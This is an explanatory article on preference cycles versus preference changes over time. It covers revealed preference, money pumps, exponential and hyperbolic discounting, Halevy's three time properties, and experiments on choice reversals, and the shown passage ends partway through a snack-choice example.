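# Preference Cycles and Changing Preferences: Telling Them Apart and What Each Costs

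## Preferences, cycles and the ways an apparent cycle can arise

A preference is a person's own ranking of two things, either one above the other or both as equally good. Economists and decision theorists mostly assume that a rational person's preferences form a single order from best to worst. Observed choices often don't fit such an order, because some form cycles and others reverse from one week to the next. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about what these patterns reveal, and about whether a clever trader could make money from people who show them.

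Suppose Ana buys lunch at the same canteen every day. On Monday she chooses soup over salad, on Tuesday salad over a sandwich, and on Wednesday a sandwich over soup. No ranking of the three lunches from best to worst fits all three choices. Her preferences may form a cycle, but she could have made the same choices because she had grown tired of soup by Wednesday, had heard something about the kitchen, was unusually hungry, or hardly cared what she ate.

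### Rankings and choices

The usual definitions start from weak preference. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), A ≽ B means the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ~ B, holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C, also A ≽ C. They are acyclic if no series of options runs A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁. A preference cycle is a series of this kind, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, in which the agent holds all the strict preferences at the same time.

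Acyclicity asks for less than transitivity does. Take a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbours, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Transitivity fails, because 999 indifferences in a row ought to add up to one more. There is still no cycle in the sense just given, since whatever strict preferences the drinker has all point towards less sugar. (Some writers use "cyclic" more widely, for any loop with at least one strict link, and would count this one.)

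Preferences can form a cycle without a change of mind. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone choosing among coffees with one, two or three lumps of sugar. This person cannot taste a difference of one lump, so for health reasons they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because they have a sweet tooth.

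If A ≻ B means that the agent does not rank B at least as high as A, then A ≻ B and B ≻ A cannot both hold at once, so the shortest possible cycle has three members. If Ana takes soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Thursday, and the lunches are the same on both days, her choices do not show a cycle. Either something changed in between, or at least one of the choices does not reflect her ranking.

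All this concerns rankings, but an observer sees only choices. Theories of revealed preference connect the two. As Da Silva and Bonini explain in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, and philosophers still disagree about whether preferences are mental states that help to cause choices or only summaries of choice patterns.

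The disagreement matters for cycles. In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the passage of time was unnecessary, because someone with cyclic preferences who is offered all three options at once will like another option better than whichever one they take. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, replied that one choice among three options reveals only which of them the person ranked first. A person can display a cycle only by choosing several times, which takes time. Piper's reply assumes that choice is the only criterion of preference. Gustafsson's later book treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way when comparing them, and on that view Ana could hold all three of her rankings at noon on Monday, before choosing anything. Piper seems right that it takes several choices to reveal a cycle, and Gustafsson seems right that those choices are evidence of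 dispositions. A cycle consists of rankings that a person holds at the same time, but choices come one after another, and Ana's rankings could change between Monday and Wednesday.

### Six explanations of one pattern

"Apparent cycle" is a useful name for a circular pattern in observed choices or valuations, whatever its cause. At least six causes are possible.

| Explanation | In Ana's case | Observation that would support it |
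|---|---|---|
| Constant cycle | All week she ranks soup ≻ salad ≻ sandwich ≻ soup | The same circle, in the same direction, whenever she meets the three pairs close together and in like conditions |
| Shift over time | By Wednesday she has gone off soup | Choices from any one day fit a single ranking, but the ranking differs between days |
| New information | On Tuesday night she learns that the soup comes from a tin | The change follows the news, and people who knew all along do not show it |
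| Context or internal state | She skipped breakfast on Wednesday | The choice varies with hunger or with the menu, whatever the date |
| Measuring procedure | The Wednesday result comes from prices she named, not from a choice | Two procedures give different orders for the same lunches on the same day |
| Random error | She picks without much thought | Her choices from a single pair vary, and circles are about as common as chance predicts |

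Only the first row describes a preference cycle. In the other cases, Ana could have had an ordinary ranking at every moment of the week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) similarly distinguishes people who choose badly over time because their preferences reverse as a reward comes near from people who do so because their preferences are "stable but intransitive". The reversal is an effect of discounting, which is giving less weight to what lies further off.

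Some neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. A preference shift, strictly, is a change in how someone ranks the same fully described options. If Ana learns that the soup is tinned, her ranking of fresh soup, tinned soup and salad may not have changed; she was wrong about which soup the canteen sold. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is compatible with stable preferences and changing information, prices and incomes. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since people seem to outgrow things they once loved without learning any new fact about them. Other cases fall in between, as when someone tries an unfamiliar dish, dislikes it, and so learns about their own taste. *Revealing Preference Discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2025) models people who find out what they like by choosing, and sorts them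 by their prior beliefs and by whether they think ahead to later choices.

The effects of time and internal state are also hard to separate, because by Wednesday time had passed and the chooser was hungrier than on Monday. Krügel and Uhl (2023) argue that shifts due to the passage of time alone and shifts due to bodily or environmental conditions are very difficult to distinguish empirically, even though they have quite different implications for which of a person's preferences to count as rational. A change of state can produce a cycle as well as a simple reversal. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* identifies mixed motivations within one test as a source of circular triples, since an animal might choose from hunger in one pair and from thirst in the next.

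Random error can produce an apparent cycle. Pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, of which six fit a ranking and two are circular. A person who is indifferent among three lunches and picks at random will therefore produce a cycle one time in four. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses the same count as the chance baseline for fish choosing among three males. The record will not show the indifference, because a forced choice requires the participant to pick something. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that a test that presents each pair once therefore yields a complete and asymmetric relation by construction.

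Even a person with a firm ranking A ≻ B ≻ C will sometimes choose in a circle by mistake. Suppose the person slips and picks the lower-ranked option with probability e in each pair, independently of the other pairs. A circle appears if the person slips only on A against C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or slips on both of the other pairs but not on A against C, which has probability e²(1 − e). These sum to e(1 − e). With a slip rate of 10%, about nine in every hundred people with orderly preferences would show a circle like Ana's.

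Repeating the same choices helps more than counting circular ones when telling a preference cycle from changing preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) examined people with damage to a region at the front of the brain that is active when people judge value. Earlier researchers had found that such patients make more circular choices than healthy people, and took this as a sign of irrational preference. Yu and colleagues also found more circular choices among the patients (9.9% against 5.7%). But they gave every participant each of ten pairs fifteen times, in each of three categories (artworks, chocolate bars and gambles), and tested the results against a model in which every choice follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking can vary from one choice to the next. Across patients and controls, the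 data were consistent with the model in 124 of 129 tests, and none of the five failures came from patients with this damage. Their preferences were less stable than other people's but showed no sign of being cyclic.

Inconsistent choices can be explained in two ways, which Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compare in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. In the first, a person's ranking varies and their choices always match it, so the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y. In the second, the ranking is fixed but the person sometimes chooses in error, with a probability of at most one half for any pair. Brown and colleagues applied both models to an earlier brain-imaging study in which thirty people had each made 200 choices between lotteries. The original index had labelled eighteen of them intransitive.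 In the new analysis, a transitive model fitted best for fourteen of the thirty, nine were undecidable, and models that allow intransitive rankings fitted best for the remaining seven. The new analysis therefore reduces the evidence for real cycles but does not eliminate it.

### The dean's three contracts

The diagnosis matters in practice because a person with a constant cycle looks easy to exploit. The standard example, which Gustafsson retells, goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A professor with a job offer visits the dean, who has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the better title is worth the slightly lower salary. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

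The professor has an offer of contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the professor pays him $20 to switch to it. The professor then pays another $20 to switch from C to B, and a third $20 to switch from B back to A. The professor now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at C again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it paying for something it could have kept for free.

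Write ⟨A, 60⟩ for holding contract A after paying $60. The professor's preferences along the way are

⟨C, 20⟩ ≻ ⟨A, 0⟩, ⟨B, 40⟩ ≻ ⟨C, 20⟩, ⟨A, 60⟩ ≻ ⟨B, 40⟩.

The professor considers every trade an improvement, yet would rather have ⟨A, 0⟩ than ⟨A, 60⟩. The scheme rests on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences explains using a stamp collector with the same problem. The goods must be combinable with money, and at each step there must be some positive sum that the agent will pay for the preferred option, however much the agent has already paid.

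The dean makes much less money if the cycle is only apparent. Suppose a professor cared most about titles in the spring but cares most about pay by autumn. They give the dean $20 to move from A to C, get what they now want, and have no reason to pay again unless their old preference returns. A professor who chooses at random may accept one trade and refuse the next, so the dean cannot count on a full cycle of trades. Any of these professors could have made the same three choices beforehand.

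How the professor thinks about the future makes a difference as well. In the story the professor takes each offer as it comes, and someone who saw the third trade coming might decline the second (though Gustafsson has other pumps for people with foresight). Writers on choice over time distinguish four kinds of agent:

- A myopic agent judges each trade as if it were the only one.
- A naive agent makes the plan it now likes best without asking whether it will later depart from it.
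- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and chooses now in the light of them.
- A resolute agent carries out an earlier plan even when it would now prefer to depart from it.

The dean's visitor is myopic. The other three kinds of agent differ from one another only when the plan that looks best today will look worse later, which can happen in two ways. An agent with a constant cycle may abandon a plan because the options still open have changed, even though it still ranks every pair the same way. An agent whose preferences shift may abandon a plan because it now ranks the options differently, even if they are exactly the ones it planned for.

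## How discounting the future reverses a preference without creating a cycle

Discounting is the most studied cause of preference shifts. Suppose Ben can have either $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 13. On day 0, he prefers to wait for the $100. On day 10, when he could have the $50 at once, he prefers the $50. He has learned nothing new in between, and the offer has not changed. Psychologists call the $50 the smaller-sooner reward and the $100 the larger-later reward, and they have offered choices like Ben's to pigeons as well as people.

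### Exponential discounting and Strotz's argument

A discount function gives the share of its value that a reward keeps at each delay. The standard function in economics, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Samuelson, is exponential:

V = Ae^(−kD)

Here A is the reward's value if it came at once, D is its delay, V is its value now, e is the constant 2.718…, and k is the discount rate. Economists often write the same function as V = Aδ^D, where the discount factor δ = e^(−k) is the share of value left after waiting one day. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $100 be worth twice as much to Ben as $50.

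Exponential discounting cannot produce Ben's reversal. If the $50 is d days away, the $100 is d + 3 days away, and the ratio of their values is

50e^(−kd) / 100e^(−k(d + 3)) = ½e^(3k).

The delay d cancels out, so the ratio is the same every day. With k below about 0.23 per day, Ben always prefers the $100. With a higher k he always prefers the $50, so even extreme impatience would not make him reverse. At k = 0.1, the $50 and the $100 are worth 18.39 and 27.25 on day 0, and 50 and 74.08 on day 10. The $50 is worth about 67% of the $100 on both days. A reversal would still be unexplained if the second $50 pleased him less than the first. Manzini and Mariotti (2007) show in *Choice Over Time* that no utility function reconciles the reversal with a constant discount factor.

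*Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes how exponential discounting can still produce a reversal if the smaller reward has a higher discount rate than the larger one. With rates of 0.5 and 0.25 per day, Ben's smaller and larger rewards would be worth 0.34 and 3.88 on day 0 but 50 and 47.24 on day 10. This explanation requires a second parameter and some reason why the same person should discount two sums of money at different rates.

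Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions would let people keep to their own plans. He imagined someone spreading a fixed stock of consumption over a period. At date τ, the person gives the utility of date t the weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on the time between the two dates. The best plan on day 0 makes the weighted marginal utility (the benefit of consuming slightly more) equal at every date. When the person reconsiders on a later day, the remaining dates are all closer, and the old plan is still best only if their weights have kept the same proportions.

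In whole days the proof is short. Set λ(0) = 1. On day 0 the weights on days 1 and 2 are λ(1) and λ(2), and when day 1 arrives they are λ(0) and λ(1). The trade-off between the two days stays the same only if

λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0), which makes λ(2) = λ(1)².

The same step for days 2 and 3 gives λ(3) = λ(1)³, and continuing this way gives λ(n) = λ(1)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting with δ = λ(1). Strotz called this the harmony case, in which someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same decision in 1957. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) states the result for continuous time. With any other function of delay, the rate at which a person would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another changes just because time passes.

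In Strotz's account, the person applies the same discount function from a later starting point, with no unexpected change in tastes and no new information about the future. He saw nothing irrational in that, but he thought a rational person would take it into account, either by committing themselves in advance or by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. He made such a commitment himself by taking his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant earning less interest.

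### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Strotz drew a discount function that overvalues the near future, but he did not say which function people have. In *Specious Reward*, Ainslie (1975) noted that the discount curve bends upward, so value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

Ainslie got a formula for such a curve from research on animals. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein had reported the matching law, according to which animals divide their behaviour between two sources of reward in proportion to what each source yields. Ainslie applied the law to a single choice between delayed rewards. As Houser (2025), in *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, recounts, this makes the value of a reward proportional to its size divided by its delay. Taken literally, the rule gives an immediate reward infinite value. The version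 that became standard, from a 1987 paper by James Mazur, avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The symbols V, A and D mean what they did before. The constant k again measures impatience, but now a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. With k = 1 per day, which is very steep discounting, a reward keeps half its value after one day, a quarter after three days and an eleventh after ten. For Ben this gives the following values.

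| Day | $50 on day 10 | $100 on day 13 | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.55 | 100/14 = 7.14 | $100 |
| 7 | 50/4 = 12.50 | 100/7 = 14.29 | $100 |
| 8 | 50/3 = 16.67 | 100/6 = 16.67 | Neither |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25.00 | 100/5 = 20.00 | $50 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50.00 | 100/4 = 25.00 | $50 |

The ranking flips when the smaller reward is two days away. The $100 is twice as large, so Ben prefers it as long as its denominator is less than twice the smaller reward's. The three extra days raise the denominator only slightly on day 0, from 11 to 14, but they quadruple it on day 10, from 1 to 4.

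Whether a hyperbolic discounter would reverse on this pair depends on k. The two values are equal at d = 3 − 1/k days before the smaller reward. If k is less than a third per day, d is negative, so the values do not cross before the smaller reward is due, and a fairly patient Ben would hold out for the $100. He could still reverse on another pair, for example if the larger reward were only $60.

Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), brought a simpler function into economics. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and Laibson applied it to one person at different dates:

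V = A if D = 0, and V = βδ^D A if D is 1, 2, 3, …

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight on everything after the present by the same proportion. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki call β the short-run discount factor and δ the long-run one. If β = 1, the function is exponential. If β is less than 1, the trade-off between tomorrow and the day after changes overnight. Today the weights on those two days are βδ and βδ², so their ratio is 1/δ. Tomorrow the weights will be 1 and βδ, and the ratio will rise to 1/(βδ).

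If β = 0.4 and δ = 0.99 per day, then on day 0 Ben values the $50 at 18.09 and the $100 at 35.10. On day 9 he still prefers the $100, by 38.42 to 19.80. His preference switches abruptly on day 10, when the $50 becomes available. He now values it at the full 50 and the $100 at only 38.81, so he takes the $50. Cheung (2024) distinguishes present bias, which is extra impatience for the present in particular, from the diminishing impatience of hyperbolic discounting, under which the switch can come before either reward is available.

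Laibson chose the function because it mimics the hyperbola and keeps most of the exponential's mathematical convenience. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, thinks convenience was the main reason for the function's success and argues for going back to the hyperbola. He cites experiments in which people's preferences reversed while even the sooner reward was still some way off, which the hyperbola predicts but a β that singles out the present does not. This disagreement does not affect the question of cycles.

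### One ranking for each day

None of these functions can give Ben a preference cycle on any one day. Fix a day τ, and let V_τ(X) be the value of option X on that day. Ben prefers X to Y on day τ exactly when V_τ(X) is the larger number. Suppose he had a cycle on that day, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Then

V_τ(A) > V_τ(B) > V_τ(C) > V_τ(A),

and V_τ(A) would be greater than itself, which is impossible. The same goes for a cycle of any length. Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of the discount function, only on each option having one value on the day in question.

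Over the whole fortnight, Ben's rankings with subscripts for the day are

$100 ≻₀ $50 and $50 ≻₁₀ $100.

≻₀ and ≻₁₀ are different relations, and he never holds both at once. Each option keeps its own date throughout, so this is a preference shift. Without the subscripts, he would seem to prefer the $100 to the $50 and the $50 to the $100, which would be a two-step cycle.

A longer apparent cycle can arise in the same way if we add a third option, $60 on day 11, and Ben discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

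| Option | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 on day 10 | 4.55 | 50 |
| $60 on day 11 | 5.00 | 30 |
| $100 on day 13 | 7.14 | 25 |

Ben's order on day 10 is the reverse of his order on day 0. Suppose an experimenter asks him on day 0 to choose between the $100 and the $60, then between the $60 and the $50, but waits until day 10 to ask about the $50 and the $100. Ben chooses the $100, then the $60, then the $50. These choices look as circular as Ana's choices of lunch, but if he had answered all three questions on the same day, either day 0 or day 10, his answers would have formed a consistent ranking.

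The proof assumes that each option has a single value. Manzini and Mariotti set out Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 conditions for this. If a person's ranking of dated rewards is complete and transitive, favours more over less and sooner over later, and has no sudden jumps, then the ranking can be represented by one number for each dated reward. Exponential discounting also requires that adding the same delay to two rewards leaves their ranking unchanged. Hyperbolic discounting drops that requirement but keeps the transitive ranking. (The quasi-hyperbolic function does jump at the present, but it assigns numbers directly.) These models therefore assume transitivity, and whether people's same-day rankings are transitive is an empirical question.

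Some models of discounting do not give each reward a single value. In the relative discounting model of Efe Ok and Yusufcan Masatlioglu, which Manzini and Mariotti also discuss, a person compares two dated rewards directly and applies a discount specific to that pair of dates. Suppose someone takes 30% off the later reward when the gap is one day, but only 40% when it is two days. They prefer $100 today to $130 tomorrow, which counts as $91. They prefer $130 tomorrow to $180 the day after, which counts as $126 in that comparison. But they prefer the $180 to $100 today, because over two days it counts as $108. They hold all three preferences on the same day, so this is a true cycle, and it results from how they discount. Ben's kind of discounting rules out such a cycle because the value of each reward does not depend on what he compares it with.

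### Static and dynamic reversals

Researchers often look for reversals without waiting for time to pass. They ask Ben on day 0 whether he wants $50 now or $100 in three days, and then whether he wants $50 in ten days or $100 in thirteen. With k = 1, he takes the $50 in the first case, where the discounted values are $50 and $25, and the $100 in the second, where they are $4.55 and $7.14. This is a static reversal, because he ranks the two pairs differently on the same day even though the rewards in each pair are three days and $50 apart. In a dynamic reversal, he ranks the same pair differently on two different days. On day 0 Ben prefers the $100 on day 13 to the $50 on day 10, but on day 10 he prefers the $50.

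"Reversal" is a slightly odd word for the static pattern because, as Manzini and Mariotti point out, the person is stating preferences over different objects, and nothing has really reversed. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki define present bias by this kind of pattern, with all the preferences belonging to a single date. Ainslie, by contrast, treats dynamic inconsistency and the violation of stationarity as the same thing. Inferring a dynamic reversal from a static one requires an extra assumption, which Halevy (2015) isolated in *Time Consistency* by defining three properties.

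- Stationarity: on any given day, the ranking of two dated payments stays the same if both payments move by the same amount of time.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the payments are, and not on the calendar date at which the person judges them. Halevy describes this as evaluating payments in "stopwatch time".
- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated payments does not depend on the date at which the person compares them.

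Any two of these imply the third. Write (x, t) for a payment of x on date t, and ~ₜ for indifference as judged on date t. Take two dates, t and s, and two delays, a and b, and consider three statements:

(1) (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b)

(2) (x, s + a) ~ₜ (y, s + b)

(3) (x, s + a) ~ₛ (y, s + b)

Stationarity means that (1) holds exactly when (2) does, so moving both payments while the judge stays at t doesn't change the preference. Time invariance means that (1) holds exactly when (3) does, so moving the judge and the payments together doesn't change it. Time consistency means that (2) holds exactly when (3) does, so moving only the judge doesn't change it. If two of these equivalences hold for all dates, delays and payments, the third follows because those two share a statement. Halevy defines the terms using indifference, and the definitions carry over to strict preference if people prefer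 more money to less and earlier payment to later.

For Ben, let t be day 0, let s be day 10, and let the delays be zero and three days. Statement (1) concerns his choice on day 0 between $50 that day and $100 on day 3. Statement (2) concerns his choice on day 0 between $50 on day 10 and $100 on day 13, and statement (3) concerns the same choice made on day 10. With k = 1, he chooses $50 in the first case, $100 in the second and $50 in the third. A static reversal is a difference between the first two choices, and a dynamic reversal is a difference between the last two. A researcher can predict the dynamic reversal from the static one only if Ben's discounting is time invariant.

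### Calendar dates and delays

Time invariance can fail for ordinary reasons. Strotz considered the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight he gives this pleasure changes as the day approaches if it depends on how many weeks away the day is, but not if it depends on the day being his birthday.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes this the central point. He imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter's consumption, with a discount rate of 10% a year up to 2015 and 5% a year from then until 2025, because he expects her to become less impatient. His rate varies, but his plan is consistent, because in 2014 he will still apply 5% to the years after 2015. The plan would become inconsistent if he started afresh each year, always applying 10% to the next seven years and 5% to the years beyond. (Rasmusen calls any schedule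 with fixed calendar dates "exponential", which is a wider use of the word than the usual one.)

Both kinds of schedule can give the same weights on day 0, so asking Ben that day about dated payments could not show which kind he has. His hyperbolic weights on day 0 are 1/11 for day 10 and 1/14 for day 13. If those weights stay attached to those dates, then on day 10 he weights day 13 by (1/14)/(1/11) = 11/14 relative to day 10. The $100 is then worth $78.57 to him, more than the $50, so he waits for it as he had planned. If his schedule instead restarts from zero on day 10, the weight for a three-day delay is 1/4, the $100 is worth $25, and he takes the $50.

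This does not conflict with Strotz's proof, which concerns weights that depend on distance alone. When weights may also vary with the date, the more general requirement behind his argument applies, that a person's later weights be a constant multiple of their earlier ones. The weights here meet that requirement, since multiplying 1/11 and 1/14 by 11 gives 1 and 11/14. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) works out the general case for an agent whose discount function may change with age. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes group preferences that are time consistent even though they are neither stationary nor time invariant.

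Caution alone could give a person a consistent schedule of this sort. Houser reviews a theory in which people discount because a promised reward may vanish before it arrives. If the risk is a constant λ per day, the reward survives a delay of D with probability e^(−λD), which is the exponential function. But if Ben does not know λ, and his beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging over those beliefs gives a survival probability of 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbola. If the same risk threatens both offers and both still stand after ten days, Ben should conclude that the risk is probably lower than he feared. With k = 1, the chance that the $100 lasts three more days is then (1/14)/(1/11), or 11/14 again, so he keeps to his plan. Halevy mentions this kind of perceived risk as a possible source of preferences that are time consistent but not stationary.

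Conversely, Ben can show a dynamic reversal with no static reversal on either day. Suppose he discounts exponentially every day, but his rate rises from 0.1 on day 0 to 0.3 on day 10, perhaps because he has unexpectedly run short of cash. On day 0 he prefers the $100 however far off the pair is. By day 10 the $100 is worth only $40.66 to him, so he takes the $50. The table compares all four versions of Ben.

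| How Ben discounts | Day 0: $50 now or $100 on day 3 | Day 0: $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 13 | Day 10: $50 now or $100 on day 13 | Properties that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, k = 0.1 throughout | $100 | $100 | $100 | All three |
| Hyperbolically, k = 1, starting afresh each day | $50 | $100 | $50 | Time invariance only |
| With the hyperbolic weights of day 0 fixed to calendar dates | $50 | $100 | $100 | Time consistency only |
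| Exponentially, with k rising from 0.1 to 0.3 | $100 | $100 | $50 | Stationarity only |

The second and fourth Bens make the same choices about days 10 and 13 and differ only in the choice between money now and money on day 3. Halevy therefore gave the same students all three comparisons, several weeks apart, and found that some students' choices changed over time even though their preferences had been stationary.

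## What observed changes of choice over time do and do not show

Ben's reversal on day 10 was a change of preference because the example assumed that he had learned nothing new and that the offer was the same. An experimenter can't assume that. If someone plans in March to wait for the larger payment and in April takes the smaller one, their ranking may have changed, or they may have run out of cash, learned something about the options, or never worked out carefully what the later payment was worth to them. And much of the evidence for reversals comes from people who made all their choices on one day.

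### Reversals without waiting

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a larger, later reward and a smaller, earlier one. They varied both delays but kept the gap between them fixed. As the delays got shorter, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

Kirby and Herrnstein shortened the delays in their questions rather than waiting for time to pass, so these are static reversals. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, class the experiment with others that compare choices made at a single point in time. They cite one by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, in which 82% of people preferred the sooner of two payments when it was immediate but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. Results like these are strong evidence against stationarity, as Kirby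 and Herrnstein concluded. They do not imply that people will abandon their plans unless those people also discount in "stopwatch time", as the hyperbolic Ben does.

Even within one sitting, reversals are hard to predict for a given person. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (*In search of the preference reversal zone*, 2022) estimated discount rates for each of 107 participants, using hypothetical sums of money, and calculated the delays at which that person should reverse. They allowed different rates for the smaller and larger sums, so exponential discounting could predict reversals too. They found little evidence that either model could predict where the reversals occurred.

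### The same people, weeks later

Halevy ran his experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, where first-year students could collect a delayed payment with no extra trouble. Each student filled in a list of choices between $100 immediately and an amount a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. The amount at which a student began to prefer waiting measures their impatience. A second list offered the same choices but delayed both payments by another four weeks. Four weeks later, when the $100 had become immediate, the students made the second list's choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss decided which set of answers counted. Halevy paid a few students in each class according to these lists and the rest according to similar lists built around $10.

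Each student therefore has three switching points. A student who switches at $103 on the first two lists and at $106 on the last is stationary, because moving both payments made no difference on the first day, but is neither time consistent nor time invariant. Halevy repeated the experiment with other students, who did not know in advance what the second part would contain, to check that nobody was repeating earlier answers to hedge against the coin toss.

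| Properties that hold ($100 lists) | Main experiment (117 students) | Repeat (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment 48% of the students were time consistent, 56% were stationary and 45% were time invariant. In the repeat, the shares were 42%, 58% and 47%. These counts treat any difference between two switching points as real. If one-dollar differences are ignored, the time-consistent share in the main experiment rises to 60%.

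Of the 61 time-inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 (41%) had stationary preferences. With the one-dollar allowance, 24 of 47 did, which is the source of the "about half" in Halevy's abstract. Present bias cannot explain why the students with stationary preferences reversed, because on the first day they were no more impatient about an immediate payment than about one four weeks off. Only three of the 117 students fitted the textbook pattern, in which a present-biased person applies the same discount function again at each date. In the repeat, five of the 59 students fitted it.

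The static comparison still predicted time consistency to some extent. In the main experiment, 62% of the stationary students were time consistent, against 29% of the others. But the reversals over time had no clear direction. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient as the payment approached, a majority too small to distinguish statistically from an even split.

Read and colleagues found that people changed their minds about equally often in each direction. In their first experiment, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between pairs of payments a week and a pound apart, such as £22 and £23. The usual static pattern appeared on the first Tuesday, when 47% took the sooner payment if it was due within a day and 38% or 39% took it if it was further off. The researchers also compared people's first choice from each later pair with their choice once the sooner payment was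 due. Of the 86 changes of mind, 44 were to the sooner payment and 42 to the later one.

In the second experiment, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, they were unexpectedly allowed to change their choice, and the $20 certificate was now available within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 certificate and twenty to the $21 one. Pooling both experiments, Read and colleagues estimated a 95% probability that the share of impatient switches was between 43% and 58%.

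Earlier experiments that followed people over time had disagreed. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel's 1983 study of patients in a substance-abuse programme found 26 impatient changes and four patient ones. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler, studying business students, found 29 impatient changes and 66 patient ones. Read and colleagues suspect that social influence explains the opposite results, because participants in both studies were in daily contact and could discuss the offers, but this is only a conjecture. Read and colleagues' own null result concerns an extra pound or dollar, and may not apply to heroin or chocolate, where craving is part of the problem.

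People in the second experiment also explained their choices. One woman had planned to wait but took the $20 because she realised her husband's birthday was coming up. Another had just given notice at her job and felt short of money. In both cases something had happened between the two dates, so a discount function is not needed to explain the switch.

### An agent that learns

A much-cited 1984 study found that many women who had decided against anaesthesia in childbirth asked for it once labour became painful. As Read and colleagues point out, nearly all of those who changed their minds were first-time mothers. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. A first-time mother who asks for anaesthesia may have learned how much labour hurts without changing her preferences about pain that severe.

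Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, worked out how much this kind of explanation can account for. They consider a person who ranks some options in advance, at time 0, and again at time 1, after learning something relevant such as how hungry or busy they are. Each possible condition at time 1 is a "state", and the person has a fixed utility for every option in every state. At time 0 the person knows only the probabilities of the states, so they rank the options by average utility. At time 1 they rank them by utility in the actual state. Such a person is time consistent, even if their choice changes, because their ranking of fully described options, such as "fruit when I have overeaten", stays the same.

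In a snack experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998, about 50% of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when given a surprise chance to revise their choice on the day. Most people who switched went from healthy to unhealthy. Economists have often cited the experiment as a standard case of time inconsistency.

Strack and Taubinsky show that consistent people can produce the pattern. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day. A gorged person values the healthy snack 5 units above the unhealthy one, and anyone else values the unhealthy snack 1 unit above the healthy one. Someone who does not know in advance how they will feel plans to eat the healthy snack, because its expected advantage when they are gorged (0.2 × 5 = 1) exceeds the unhealthy snack's expected advantage when they are not (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Suppose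 also that 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel.

- A week ahead, all of the uninformed choose the healthy snack, and so do the fifth of the informed who will be gorged. That makes 38% + 12.4%, or about 50%.
- On the day, only the gorged choose it, which is 20% of everyone.
- The people who switch are the uninformed who turn out not to be gorged, about 30% of everyone. They all switch to the unhealthy snack.

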